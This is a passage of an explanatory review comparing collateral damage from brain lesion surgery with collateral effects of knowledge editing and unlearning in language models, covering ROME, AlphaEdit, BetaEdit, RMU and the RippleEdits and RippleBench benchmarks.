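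A direct comparison found a much larger difference. In *Superior Verbal Memory Outcome After Stereotactic Laser Amygdalohippocampotomy*, Drane, Willie and colleagues (2021) tested 40 laser patients and 40 open-surgery patients on a list of 15 words, before surgery and about a year after it. Among those who had surgery on the side dominant for language, 9 of 19 open-surgery patients and 2 of 19 laser patients got reliably worse. Seizure control did not explain this, because it did not differ significantly between the groups. After surgery, 21 of the 40 open-surgery patients and 18 of the 40 laser patients were free of disabling seizures.

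The most informative patients in this study had mesial temporal sclerosis, in which the hippocampus is scarred and shrunken. Such a hippocampus has probably already lost much of its role in memory, so destroying it should impair memory little. Among these patients, when surgery was on the dominant side, memory fell by at least one standard deviation in only 2 of 14 after laser surgery, but in 8 of 10 after open surgery. The open operations must have damaged something else that memory depends on. They removed the entorhinal cortex and cut the white matter connecting the temporal lobe to the rest of the brain, and the laser did not directly damage either.

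Drane and colleagues did not assign patients at random, however. Most of those offered a choice preferred the laser, and many of the open-surgery patients came from a different hospital. *Neurocognitive and Seizure Outcomes of Selective Amygdalohippocampectomy versus Anterior Temporal Lobectomy* followed 96 patients, 54 of them with complete test results, and found no significant difference in seizures or cognition between selective and standard open surgery, although naming tended to decline more after the standard operation. This gives less reason to think that sparing the outer surface is enough. But even selective surgery cuts through white matter, so it isolates the hippocampus's contribution less well than the laser does.

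Some of the memory loss probably comes from the hippocampus itself. A few laser patients got worse even though the probe had spared the surrounding cortex. One of them had a normal brain scan before surgery, so the surgeon may have destroyed a hippocampus that was still working well. A more precise route would not prevent this part of the loss, because the same tissue both causes the seizures and stores the memories. The surgeon has to weigh seizure control against memory.

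### Focused-ultrasound thalamotomy

Surgeons can treat essential tremor by destroying part of the ventral intermediate nucleus, the same thalamic target that they stimulate. They can do this without opening the skull, by focusing ultrasound from many directions on one point until the tissue there heats up and dies. The operation, called thalamotomy, usually treats one side of the brain.

In *Unilateral magnetic resonance-guided focused ultrasound for medication-refractory essential tremor*, Ghanouni, Krishna and colleagues (2025) followed 61 patients. Tremor and hand function on the treated side had improved by 62 percent after one year and 52 percent after five. The table shows how many patients had the main side effects at any time and how many still had them later.

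| Side effect | At any time | At 6 months | At 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 23 of 61 (38%) | 12 of 57 (21%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Numbness or tingling | 21 of 61 (34%) | 13 of 57 (23%) | 4 of 26 (15%) |
| Gait disturbance | 9 of 61 (15%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 1 of 26 (4%) |
| Slurred speech | 7 of 61 (11%) | 2 of 57 (4%) | 0 of 26 |

Most of the effects were mild, and none began more than 30 days after treatment. But the five-year figures cover fewer than half of the patients, and some of those who left the study may still have had symptoms. The rates for individual side effects also understate how many patients were affected. At five years, 14 of the 26 patients still in the study had at least one side effect.

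Other groups of patients recovered their balance faster. In *Focused Ultrasound Thalamotomy for the Treatment of Essential Tremor*, 40 of 48 patients had balance problems a day after treatment, five had them after a month and none had them after a year. Sensory symptoms lasted longer and still affected four patients after two years. Swelling around the lesion probably causes much of the early symptoms and subsides within weeks, although other regions may also take over some of the lost function.

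Numbness and imbalance, the two most common side effects, may have different causes. The thalamic nucleus for touch lies just behind the target, so heat that spreads a few millimetres too far can cause numbness. More accurate targeting should prevent this. If imbalance comes from damage to the target itself, it is harder to avoid, because the target relays signals from the cerebellum, which coordinates walking as well as hand movements.

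The risk also depends on whether the other side of the brain is intact. *Safety and efficacy of bilateral staged focused ultrasound thalamotomy* followed 20 patients who had a second operation to create a lesion on the opposite side. Six months after the first operation, one patient had abnormal sensations such as tingling. Six months after the second, the number was six, and all five new cases involved the tongue. One possible reason is that both halves of the thalamus receive signals from the tongue, so one side can partly make up for the other until the surgeon damages both.

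### Predicting what a patient will lose

Before temporal lobe surgery, doctors find out which hemisphere is dominant for language. Functional MRI shows where blood flow rises while the patient does a language task. In the older Wada test, a doctor injects an anaesthetic into the artery supplying one hemisphere and checks whether the patient can still speak and remember. Doctors can't reliably tell from the side of surgery alone whether they will be operating on the dominant hemisphere, since 11 of the 80 patients studied by Drane and colleagues were not left-dominant.

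Locating the individual areas is harder. Functional MRI can't show which of the active areas are necessary for naming, so surgeons also use stimulation mapping to disrupt them one at a time. The surgeon wakes the patient during the operation, applies a weak current to one spot on the cortex for a few seconds, and asks the patient to name a picture. If the patient can't, the surgeon tries to spare that spot. Doctors can run the same test through electrodes implanted days earlier. *Age of epilepsy onset as modulating factor for naming deficit* reports that testing with such electrodes has located a naming area on the underside of the temporal lobe, around the fusiform gyrus, and that functional MRI points to the same gyrus.

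Mapping protects only the abilities that the surgeon tests. Naming a picture takes seconds, but testing whether a patient remembers a list of words half an hour later takes too long to repeat at each spot. The patients of Drane and colleagues illustrate this limit. Of the 19 who had open surgery on the dominant side, 13 had operations that surgeons tailored to the individual, usually with speech mapping, and six had selective operations. Nine of the 19 lost verbal memory, so at least three of those nine had tailored operations.

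A brief current can also spread to neighbouring cortex and make a dispensable spot look essential. In other cases it can fail to reveal a loss that appears only when a larger area is removed, because nearby tissue can compensate for one disabled spot but not for several.

*Age of epilepsy onset as modulating factor for naming deficit* concludes that nobody can predict even a decline in naming with certainty, although doctors can combine several risk factors into an estimate for each patient. *A systematic survey of the measures used to identify postoperative changes* lists the main factors as surgery on the dominant side, later onset of epilepsy, older age and better language before the operation. Patients with better language have more to lose, though some of their measured decline may reflect unusually good first scores, as with verbal fluency. The survey adds that hospitals use different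 tests and different rules for what counts as a decline, which makes forecasts hard to check. Reported rates of naming loss after left-sided surgery range from 17 to 54 percent.

During thalamotomy, surgeons can test the effect of a lesion before they make it permanent. Ghanouni and colleagues raised the temperature in steps, examined the patient after each one and moved the focus if necessary. But as *Clinical Characteristics of Patients with Gait Instability after MR-Guided Focused Ultrasound Thalamotomy* points out, a patient whose head is fixed in a frame can't stand up, so surgeons can't test walking. That may be one reason imbalance is so common, but it can't be the whole explanation, because patients can report numbness during the procedure and a third of them still developed it. The final lesion is larger than the spot the surgeon tested, and swelling extends the damage further.

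### Lesions compared with stimulation

A surgeon can enlarge a lesion but can't shrink it. If tremor returns after thalamotomy, the patient can have a second ultrasound treatment or have an electrode implanted. Four of the patients treated by Ghanouni and colleagues left the study after choosing one of these options. A patient whose seizures continue after laser ablation can have open surgery. But if the lesion impairs balance or memory, the patient can only wait for the brain to recover.

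A clinician can adjust or stop stimulation from an electrode, whereas a lesion is permanent. This matters most when a patient needs treatment on both sides of the brain, because if two electrodes together impair speech or balance, the clinician can turn one down. The clinician can also raise the current as the disease progresses.

Stimulation is only partly reversible, though, because the injury from inserting the electrode remains. Patients must also live with the implanted hardware, which is unsuitable for some. For those patients, a lesion with a one-in-five chance of imbalance at six months may be the better option, especially if tremor prevents them from eating or writing.

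## Knowledge editing: how changing one fact disturbs others

Knowledge editing directly alters a small number of a language model's weights to change a fact the model has learned. Retraining a large model to correct one wrong or outdated fact would be very expensive. The aim is to replace one answer with another and leave the rest of the model as it was.

The most common methods look for a part of the network that affects the fact, then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best known of these locate-then-edit methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

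### Finding a layer

ROME's developers used causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run but, at one position in the text, restore the activations of a few neighbouring layers to their values in the normal run. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more information about the fact those activations carry.

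On average, the recovery pointed to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the early and middle layers. An MLP is a block in each layer that processes each token (a word or word fragment) separately.

Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a layer's tracing effect does not predict how well edits to that layer work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and edited each fact at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

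These percentages partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Edits therefore work even in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same running record of the text, so an edited layer can supply a new answer even if the old one came from elsewhere. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

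### Writing a new value

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns the input into a vector called the key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce a vector called the value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the running record. W therefore acts as a store in which each key retrieves a value. The key for the Space Needle depends mainly on its name, and the value helps later layers produce the answer "Seattle".

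Suppose an engineer wants the answer to be "Paris". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes how ROME would do this. It runs the model and records the key at the last token of the subject, "Space Needle". It then adjusts the value in small steps, without changing any weights, until the model answers "Paris". Finally, it changes W so that the recorded key returns the new value:

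W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ, where Λ = (v_e − Wk_e) / ((C⁻¹k_e)ᵀk_e).

W is the original matrix and W_new is the edited one. The vector k_e is the key of the edited fact, and v_e is its new value. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of the model's existing knowledge. The symbol ᵀ means transpose, which swaps the rows and columns of a matrix or turns a column vector into a row. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Λ is a column vector, equal to the required change in the value divided by a number that scales the update correctly. Nobody can list every key in a model, so engineers estimate C from ordinary text, such as Wikipedia.

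Multiplying W_new by k_e gives Wk_e + (v_e − Wk_e) = v_e, so the edit is exact for its own key. Of all the matrices with this property, W_new disturbs the values of the keys in K least, as measured by total squared error, but that error is still greater than zero.

### How an edit reaches other facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, used this formula to calculate what happens to another fact, j, with key k_j. Before the edit its value is Wk_j. Afterwards it is

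W_new k_j = Wk_j + Λ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀk_j.

Substituting the definition of Λ gives

W_new k_j = Wk_j + p(k_e, k_j)(v_e − Wk_e), where p(k_e, k_j) = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e).

The last term is the interference. When the edit changes its target, it also adds a fraction p of that change to fact j. If p is 0, fact j keeps its value, and if p is 1, it receives the whole change.

For example, let C be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let k_e = (1, 0) and k_j = (0.6, 0.8). Then p = 0.6/1 = 0.6. If the edit changes its target's value by (−1, 1), the value of fact j changes by (−0.6, 0.6). The model may still answer correctly about fact j if the new value still makes the old answer the most likely one.

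These two keys are about 53 degrees apart. The disturbance to the other fact depends on the cosine of this angle, while the loss to another feature from projecting out a direction depends on the square of the cosine. The disturbance therefore shrinks more slowly as the angle grows. Two keys of equal length that are 85 degrees apart still have a p of 0.087, so almost 9 percent of the change reaches the other fact.

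With repeated edits the interference adds up. After n edits, the value of fact j has moved by

p(k_1, k_j)δ_1 + p(k_2, k_j)δ_2 + … + p(k_n, k_j)δ_n,

where k_i is the key of the i-th edit and δ_i is the change that this edit makes to its own target. Facts edited early also suffer interference from every later edit.

Hu and colleagues argue that this total grows in proportion to the number of edits. But they found that p averages about zero across pairs of facts, so some contributions should cancel. If p had a typical size of 0.01 and the changes were independent and equally large, it would take about 10,000 edits to move fact j as far as one full edit would, because 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. If all the changes pointed the same way, 100 edits would be enough. The damage therefore builds up faster when the edits resemble one another.

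### Overlap between keys in real models

Two keys that look similar can interfere less than expected because p contains C⁻¹. Many keys have large components in the same few directions. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks those components, so the update relies more on directions that few other keys use. An equivalent method is to whiten the keys, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then measure the overlap between the rescaled keys.

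Suppose an engineer edits the fact with key (0.6, 0.8) and checks the one with key (1, 0). If C is the identity, p is again 0.6. If the first dimension is more heavily used, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, p falls to 0.15/0.73, or about 0.21, because the keys overlap only in that dimension. If the engineer instead edits the fact with key (1, 0), with the same C, p for the other fact is still 0.6. Interference between two facts can therefore be stronger in one direction than in the other.

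Hu and colleagues measured p for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models. Every layer of every model showed some overlap, consistent with superposition. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Within each of three model families, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models, so a typical pair of facts interfered less. Later layers usually had more overlap than earlier ones.

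However, a larger model did not separate the most similar pairs. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the 20 highest values ranged from 1.00 down to 0.61. In the first layer of GPT-J, a much larger model, 14 of the top 20 were 1.00 and the next was only 0.13. One of those 14 pairs was the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues conclude that an edit in this layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

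They attribute such high values to the facts being closely related. But "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" also scored 1.00, and the less extreme pairs included "Honda CBX" and "Final Fantasy X". The names in each pair end the same way, and the researchers took each key at the name's last token. The first layer may have had little information beyond that token. ROME usually edits a later layer, where the model has had more chance to combine the name's tokens. The first-layer values therefore probably overstate how closely these facts are linked in practice.

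### Is overlap the fundamental reason?

Hu and colleagues show that overlapping keys make perfect editing impossible with this formula, and they call superposition "the fundamental reason" why repeated editing fails. But interference is the product of the overlap and the size of the change, and they say little about the size.

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* that editing changes the weights too much, so the model overfits, reproducing the new facts well at the expense of more general abilities. When they edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, 20 percent of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7 percent after one edit, and 73 percent had after 15 edits.

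To limit this, Gu and colleagues kept only the 40 percent of changes that were largest relative to the original weights. Editing remained over 94 percent as effective, and the model retained more of its ability to summarise text and answer questions, although the benefit for judging sentiment was unclear. The result supports the view that many changes were unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out interference, because a smaller update also disturbs overlapping facts less.

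Some damage has little to do with the formula. Gu and colleagues also tested a method called KN, which looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights. A single KN edit cut the scores of LLaMA-1, a model with 7 billion parameters, to almost zero on all eight general tasks they tried, from arithmetic to summarisation, so this damage can't come from a gradual build-up. The derivation by Hu and colleagues also covers only one matrix and ignores how an edit changes the keys in later layers.

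Another explanation concerns the structure of the weights. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that repeated edits gradually distort the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, which matter for general abilities. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfered with those directions preserved more of these abilities. Accumulated interference could cause damage partly through this distortion, so the explanations do not necessarily conflict.

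### Changes that an edit should cause

Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers to some related questions. If an engineer changes the model's answer about who a person's mother is, the new mother's other children should become that person's siblings. These consequences are part of the target function, so the edit is incomplete without them. A collateral effect is a change to an answer that should have stayed the same.

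*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that measures both. It contains about 5,000 edits, each tested with up to six types of question. The table shows the paper's example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the question checks | Should the edit affect it? |
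|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Whether Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, his full name | Yes |
| Preservation | Whether Tyka Nelson is still his sibling | No |
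| Relation specificity | Who Prince's mother is | No |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. Some edits were real facts too recent for the models to have learned. Others were deliberately false, including some about popular subjects, where one change should affect many other facts. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences better, while edits to popular subjects led to more logical errors.

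Later papers disagree about which consequence is hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the two compositional tests, which require two steps of reasoning, and that performance falls further with more steps.

The interference formula suggests why edits miss wanted consequences and cause unwanted ones. An update spreads to other facts according to how much their keys overlap, not how they are logically related. The key for a new sibling's name may hardly overlap with the key for "Prince", so the edit leaves the model's facts about the sibling unchanged, while facts about an unrelated name with a similar key can change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which can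 differ from the connections a person would expect.

In tests by Cohen and colleagues, the best method stated the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the model's weights. This let the model use the fact in its reasoning while leaving everything it had stored intact. The method still left considerable room for improvement, and the engineer must supply the fact in every prompt.

### One edit and many edits

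A single edit can look almost harmless in broad tests. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited OLMo-7B to stop it reproducing passages from its training text. They weren't correcting facts, but their method also changes what selected MLP neurons write to the running record. When they restored the original weights between edits, accuracy on three general tests changed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

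The damage was greater in more closely matched tests. The researchers checked other contexts in which the model should produce the tokens the edit had suppressed. Edits harmed 19 percent of these cases, compared with 4 percent for REVS, a rival method.

They then made 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights. The table gives averages over three orderings of the same edits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher values are worse.

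| Edits so far | Passages no longer reproduced | Increase in perplexity (from 16.6) | Change in factual question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 0.3 | +0.2 points |
| 25 | 89% | 0.9 | −1.0 points |
| 50 | 92% | 1.3 | −1.3 points |
| 100 | 98% | 52.9 | −15.3 points |

The damage grew slowly up to 50 edits and then sharply, and it depended heavily on the order of the edits. After the same 100 edits, perplexity rose by only 1.5 in one order and by 108 in another. Testing only one order could therefore make the method look safe or very damaging. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 after 100 edits, but when the researchers tried several ways of generating text, they could still recover 26 percent of the passages, compared with 4 percent for their own method.

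Damage from editing facts can accumulate over a long sequence of edits. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) edited the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model one fact at a time. When the method did not account for earlier edits, the share of successful edits fell from 80 percent after 300 edits to zero after 2,000. Over the same span, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 57 to 10.

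When each new edit also included a penalty for disturbing earlier ones, after 2,000 edits 96 percent were successful and the MMLU score was 60. The penalty was meant to protect edited facts, but it also protected general knowledge. Liu and colleagues explain that it stops successive edits from accumulating in the same directions, which keeps the total change to the weights smaller. Their proof assumes that the edits don't cancel one another out.

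They also tested overlap more directly by using the key at the last token of the whole prompt, often a common word such as "is", instead of the key at the end of the subject's name. This gave many facts similar keys. Even with the penalty for disturbing earlier edits, only 55 percent of edits were successful after 300, and none were after 2,000. Because the model and the facts were the same, this is stronger evidence than the formula alone that overlap matters, although edits at a different token might also need larger changes.

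### Null-space editing

Ordinary locate-then-edit methods try to keep the disturbance to other facts small. *AlphaEdit* (2024) aims to eliminate it for a chosen set of keys. Engineers collect a sample of keys they want to protect and put them in the columns of a matrix, K₀. The directions perpendicular to every one of these keys form the null space. A projection matrix P removes every part of an update outside it. If the projected update is ΔP, then PK₀ = 0, so

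(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

Every protected key returns exactly its old value, however large the update is.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the engineer protects k_j = (0.6, 0.8) while editing k_e = (1, 0). The only direction perpendicular to k_j is (0.8, −0.6). The engineer scales this to (1, −0.75) so that the edit still works, and the update is the required change multiplied by this row. The row's dot product with k_e is 1, so k_e gets the full change. Its dot product with k_j is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the interference of 0.6 disappears.

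But the null-space update disturbs a third fact, with key (0, 1), which the engineer did not protect. The ordinary update would have left this fact alone because its key is perpendicular to k_e. The null-space update moves it by −0.75 times the required change. The null-space update is also 25 percent larger than the ordinary one, and the closer the protected key is to the edited one, the larger it must be. If the angle between those keys were 10 degrees, it would be almost six times as large as the ordinary update. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to avoid such clashes, but the protection still covers only the sampled keys.

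AlphaEdit does not fully protect even those keys. In a real model, the protected keys usually extend in every direction to some degree, so only a zero update is perpendicular to them all. AlphaEdit therefore ignores directions that the keys use only slightly. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also notes that engineers estimate the null space from a limited sample, which makes the protection approximate. As a result, each edit leaks a little into existing knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that this leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 and was often greater than with MEMIT, which has no null-space protection.

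Their own method, BetaEdit, penalises the leakage and recalculates the null space every 1,000 edits to include the facts edited so far. The table shows the percentage of successful edits on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. All three methods included a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

| Method | Llama 3, 300 edits | Llama 3, 5,000 | Llama 3, 10,000 | GPT-J, 300 edits | GPT-J, 5,000 | GPT-J, 10,000 |
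|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

BetaEdit clearly lasted longest on Llama 3, which still scored 57 on MMLU after 10,000 edits. But the share of questions about unrelated facts that the model answered as expected had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2 percent. An edited model can therefore pass a general knowledge test even after losing many individual facts.

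Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested AlphaEdit independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, with mixed results. They confirmed that it still worked after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, made in batches of 100, with 99 percent of them succeeding. But the score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89 to 69 percent. The edited models also produced incoherent text, although the researchers could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

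At 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48 or 49 percent in all four models tested. An edit counted as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, so this is about what guessing would achieve. Yet by 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 98 percent, and Liu and colleagues had found no such dip in that model. The fall may therefore be partly an artefact of the test. The evidence for Llama 3 is stronger, because both studies found damage at 5,000 edits. By 10,000, Llama 3's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and the model had become worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

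AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. Suresh and Hariharan found that only 45 percent of edits succeeded in Gemma 2, which rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the running record. They suggest that this rescaling breaks the assumption that a change in W has a proportional effect. Edits also failed in Phi-3, but the model could barely distinguish true answers from false ones in their test even before editing, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

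Protecting other facts more exactly wouldn't help update the ones that should change with an edit. Null-space editing keeps the old value of every key in the sample, including any whose facts should change. If the sample contained the key for Prince's full name, an edit made under "Prince" would leave the old list of siblings in place under the full name.

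## Unlearning: how far the damage spreads from the removed knowledge

Unlearning removes knowledge without replacing it, unlike knowledge editing, which replaces one answer with another. The target is usually a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, which engineers describe with examples instead of listing its facts. Most methods train the finished model a little further on these examples, called the forget set, and often also on a retain set of examples on which its behaviour should stay the same.

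### Three ways to make a model forget

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the correct next word. Gradient ascent does the opposite. For a prompt x with an unwanted answer y, it changes the weights to minimise

L_GA = log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of y given x. This loss has no lower limit, so it keeps pushing even after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* notes that gradient ascent works in smaller models but tends to harm the general performance of larger ones.

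Unlearning, like knowledge editing, affects other answers through overlapping gradients. Let g_i be the gradient of the unwanted answer's log-probability with respect to the model's weights, and g_j the same gradient for a harmless answer. A small step of −ηg_i changes the harmless answer's log-probability by about −η(g_i·g_j). If the two gradients have the same length and are 60 degrees apart, the harmless answer loses about half as much log-probability as the unwanted one.

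Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces the pressure as the model forgets. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original:

L_NPO = −log σ(−βh), where h = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x).

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, β is a positive setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The resulting step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by βσ(βh). If β is 1, this multiplier starts at 1/2 and falls to about 1/100 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was. With a smaller β, the multiplier falls more slowly, and NPO behaves more like gradient ascent.

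NPO still disturbs nearby facts. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) added training on neighbouring facts to NPO. This training cancels the part of each unlearning step that would alter those facts. On Mistral-7B, it raised their score for preserving other facts from 0.717 with NPO alone to 0.839.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, changes activations instead of lowering the probability of particular answers. Engineers choose a layer, a random vector u of length 1 and a scaling factor c. Training then minimises L_forget + αL_retain, where

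L_forget = average of ‖a(t) − cu‖² over tokens t in the forget set,

L_retain = average of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set.

The vector a(t) is the layer's activation for token t in the model being trained, a₀(t) is the activation in the original model, and α sets the weight of the retain term. RMU therefore pushes the activations for all tokens of hazardous text towards the same point. This removes the information later layers need to identify the text's subject, and the model often produces gibberish.

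The two terms conflict when harmless and hazardous text produce similar activations. Suppose both sets contain the same activation a₀ equally often. The combined loss is then lowest at (cu + αa₀)/(1 + α). If α is 4, the activation moves a fifth of the way towards cu. If cu is also ten times as long as a₀, cu contributes more than twice as much to the result as a₀ does. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a variant called AdapRMU limits this problem by adjusting c to the size of the original activation. But the retain term does not protect harmless text that resembles the forget set and is missing from the retain set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for perturbing activations without regard to the features they represent.

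### Why a general exam can miss the damage

Li and colleagues also introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. The biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Researchers usually call unlearning successful if a model's WMDP score drops towards the level of guessing while its MMLU score barely changes.

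MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average can hide a large loss in one of them. If unlearning cut accuracy in virology by 30 points and did not affect the other 56 subjects, the average across subjects would fall by only about half a point.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* compared MMLU with open-ended questions much closer to the target. A language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. A forget example explaining how to mix the ingredients of a bomb, for instance, might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table covers NPO, RMU and two versions of gradient ascent, LLMU and GAKL. All but RMU also trained on a retain set of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

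| Method | Average grade before | Average grade after | Answers graded 1 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| GAKL | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

None of the original models' answers scored 1. After NPO, almost a third did, although the MMLU score was unchanged.

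The test format could explain part of the contrast, because a model that can no longer write a coherent answer may still pick the right option from a list. But on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended answers to general questions, RMU lowered the average score only from 7.3 to 7.0, a much smaller loss than on the questions near the target.

Some of the damage may also come from the choice of forget set. RMU's biology examples came from biomedical papers, which contain a lot of harmless text. The training therefore targeted some of the knowledge that the researchers later counted as collateral loss.

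The researchers then searched for failures further from the target. They trained another model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only the worst cases. For RMU, 75 questions remained after filtering, and 98.7 percent of the answers scored 1. Some harmless questions that the original model answers well are therefore ones the unlearned model cannot answer at all. The percentage does not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the search selected for failure.

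Further training on the failed questions, meant to repair these knowledge holes, brought grades near the target back above 7 but also brought back harmful answers. After one version of the repair, 10 percent of answers to harmful requests were harmful again, compared with 90 percent after another. The second version also left fewer new holes, so harmless and harmful knowledge tended to recover together.

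The researchers also added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start, but this did not steadily reduce the damage to other questions. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions with a grade of 1 went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6.

### Measuring the loss at each distance

Questions near the target and a general exam still leave out everything in between. A ripple curve covers the whole range by plotting the loss of performance against semantic distance from the removed topic. Rinberg and colleagues, who developed RippleBench, define the loss on a concept c as

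Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c),

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the unlearned one, and U is accuracy on questions about c. The height of the curve at distance x is the average of Δ over all concepts at that distance. If accuracy on them drops from 80 to 60 percent, the curve is 20 points high there.

The researchers first used a language model to identify the topic of each WMDP biology question, which gave 584 seed topics. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar articles in English Wikipedia. The language model then extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. The benchmark has 352,961 distinct questions.

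Rinberg and colleagues measured distance by the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent each article's meaning, and by an article's rank in the list of similar articles. Rank depends on how extensively Wikipedia covers a subject. The 400th article on the influenza list may still be closely related, while the 50th for the Hadza people of Tanzania may be off-topic. Words with several meanings cause further errors. For example, the articles closest to the herbicide Agent Orange include an album of the same name.

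Human judgements support the broad ordering of articles by closeness. Crowd workers identified the closer article 85 to 97 percent of the time when comparing one of the ten closest articles with a distant one, but did no better than chance when both were distant.

The far end of the curve may still overstate how far the damage spreads. The same article can appear on the lists of several seed topics, and the average question appears at almost eight different distances. Since the methods tried to remove knowledge of all these topics together, an article 500 places from one seed may be right next to another seed.

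### How the eight methods differ

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The methods work in quite different ways.

| Method | What the training does |
|---|---|
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set |
| RMU | Pushes activations for hazardous text towards a random vector |
| RMU+LAT | Adds adversarial disturbances to the activations during RMU training |
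| RepNoise | Makes activations for harmful text resemble random noise |
| ELM | Makes the model imitate one that lacks the unwanted knowledge |
| RR | Moves activations for unwanted topics to perpendicular directions |
| TAR | Prepares the model to resist later training that would restore the knowledge |
| PB&J | Projects out directions for unwanted concepts while keeping those for retained ones |

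All eight unlearning methods reduced accuracy most near the target, but their effects differed further away. TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as distance increased, and with RR and PB&J, accuracy far from the target stayed close to its original level. Earlier tests of the same models had found little loss on MMLU.

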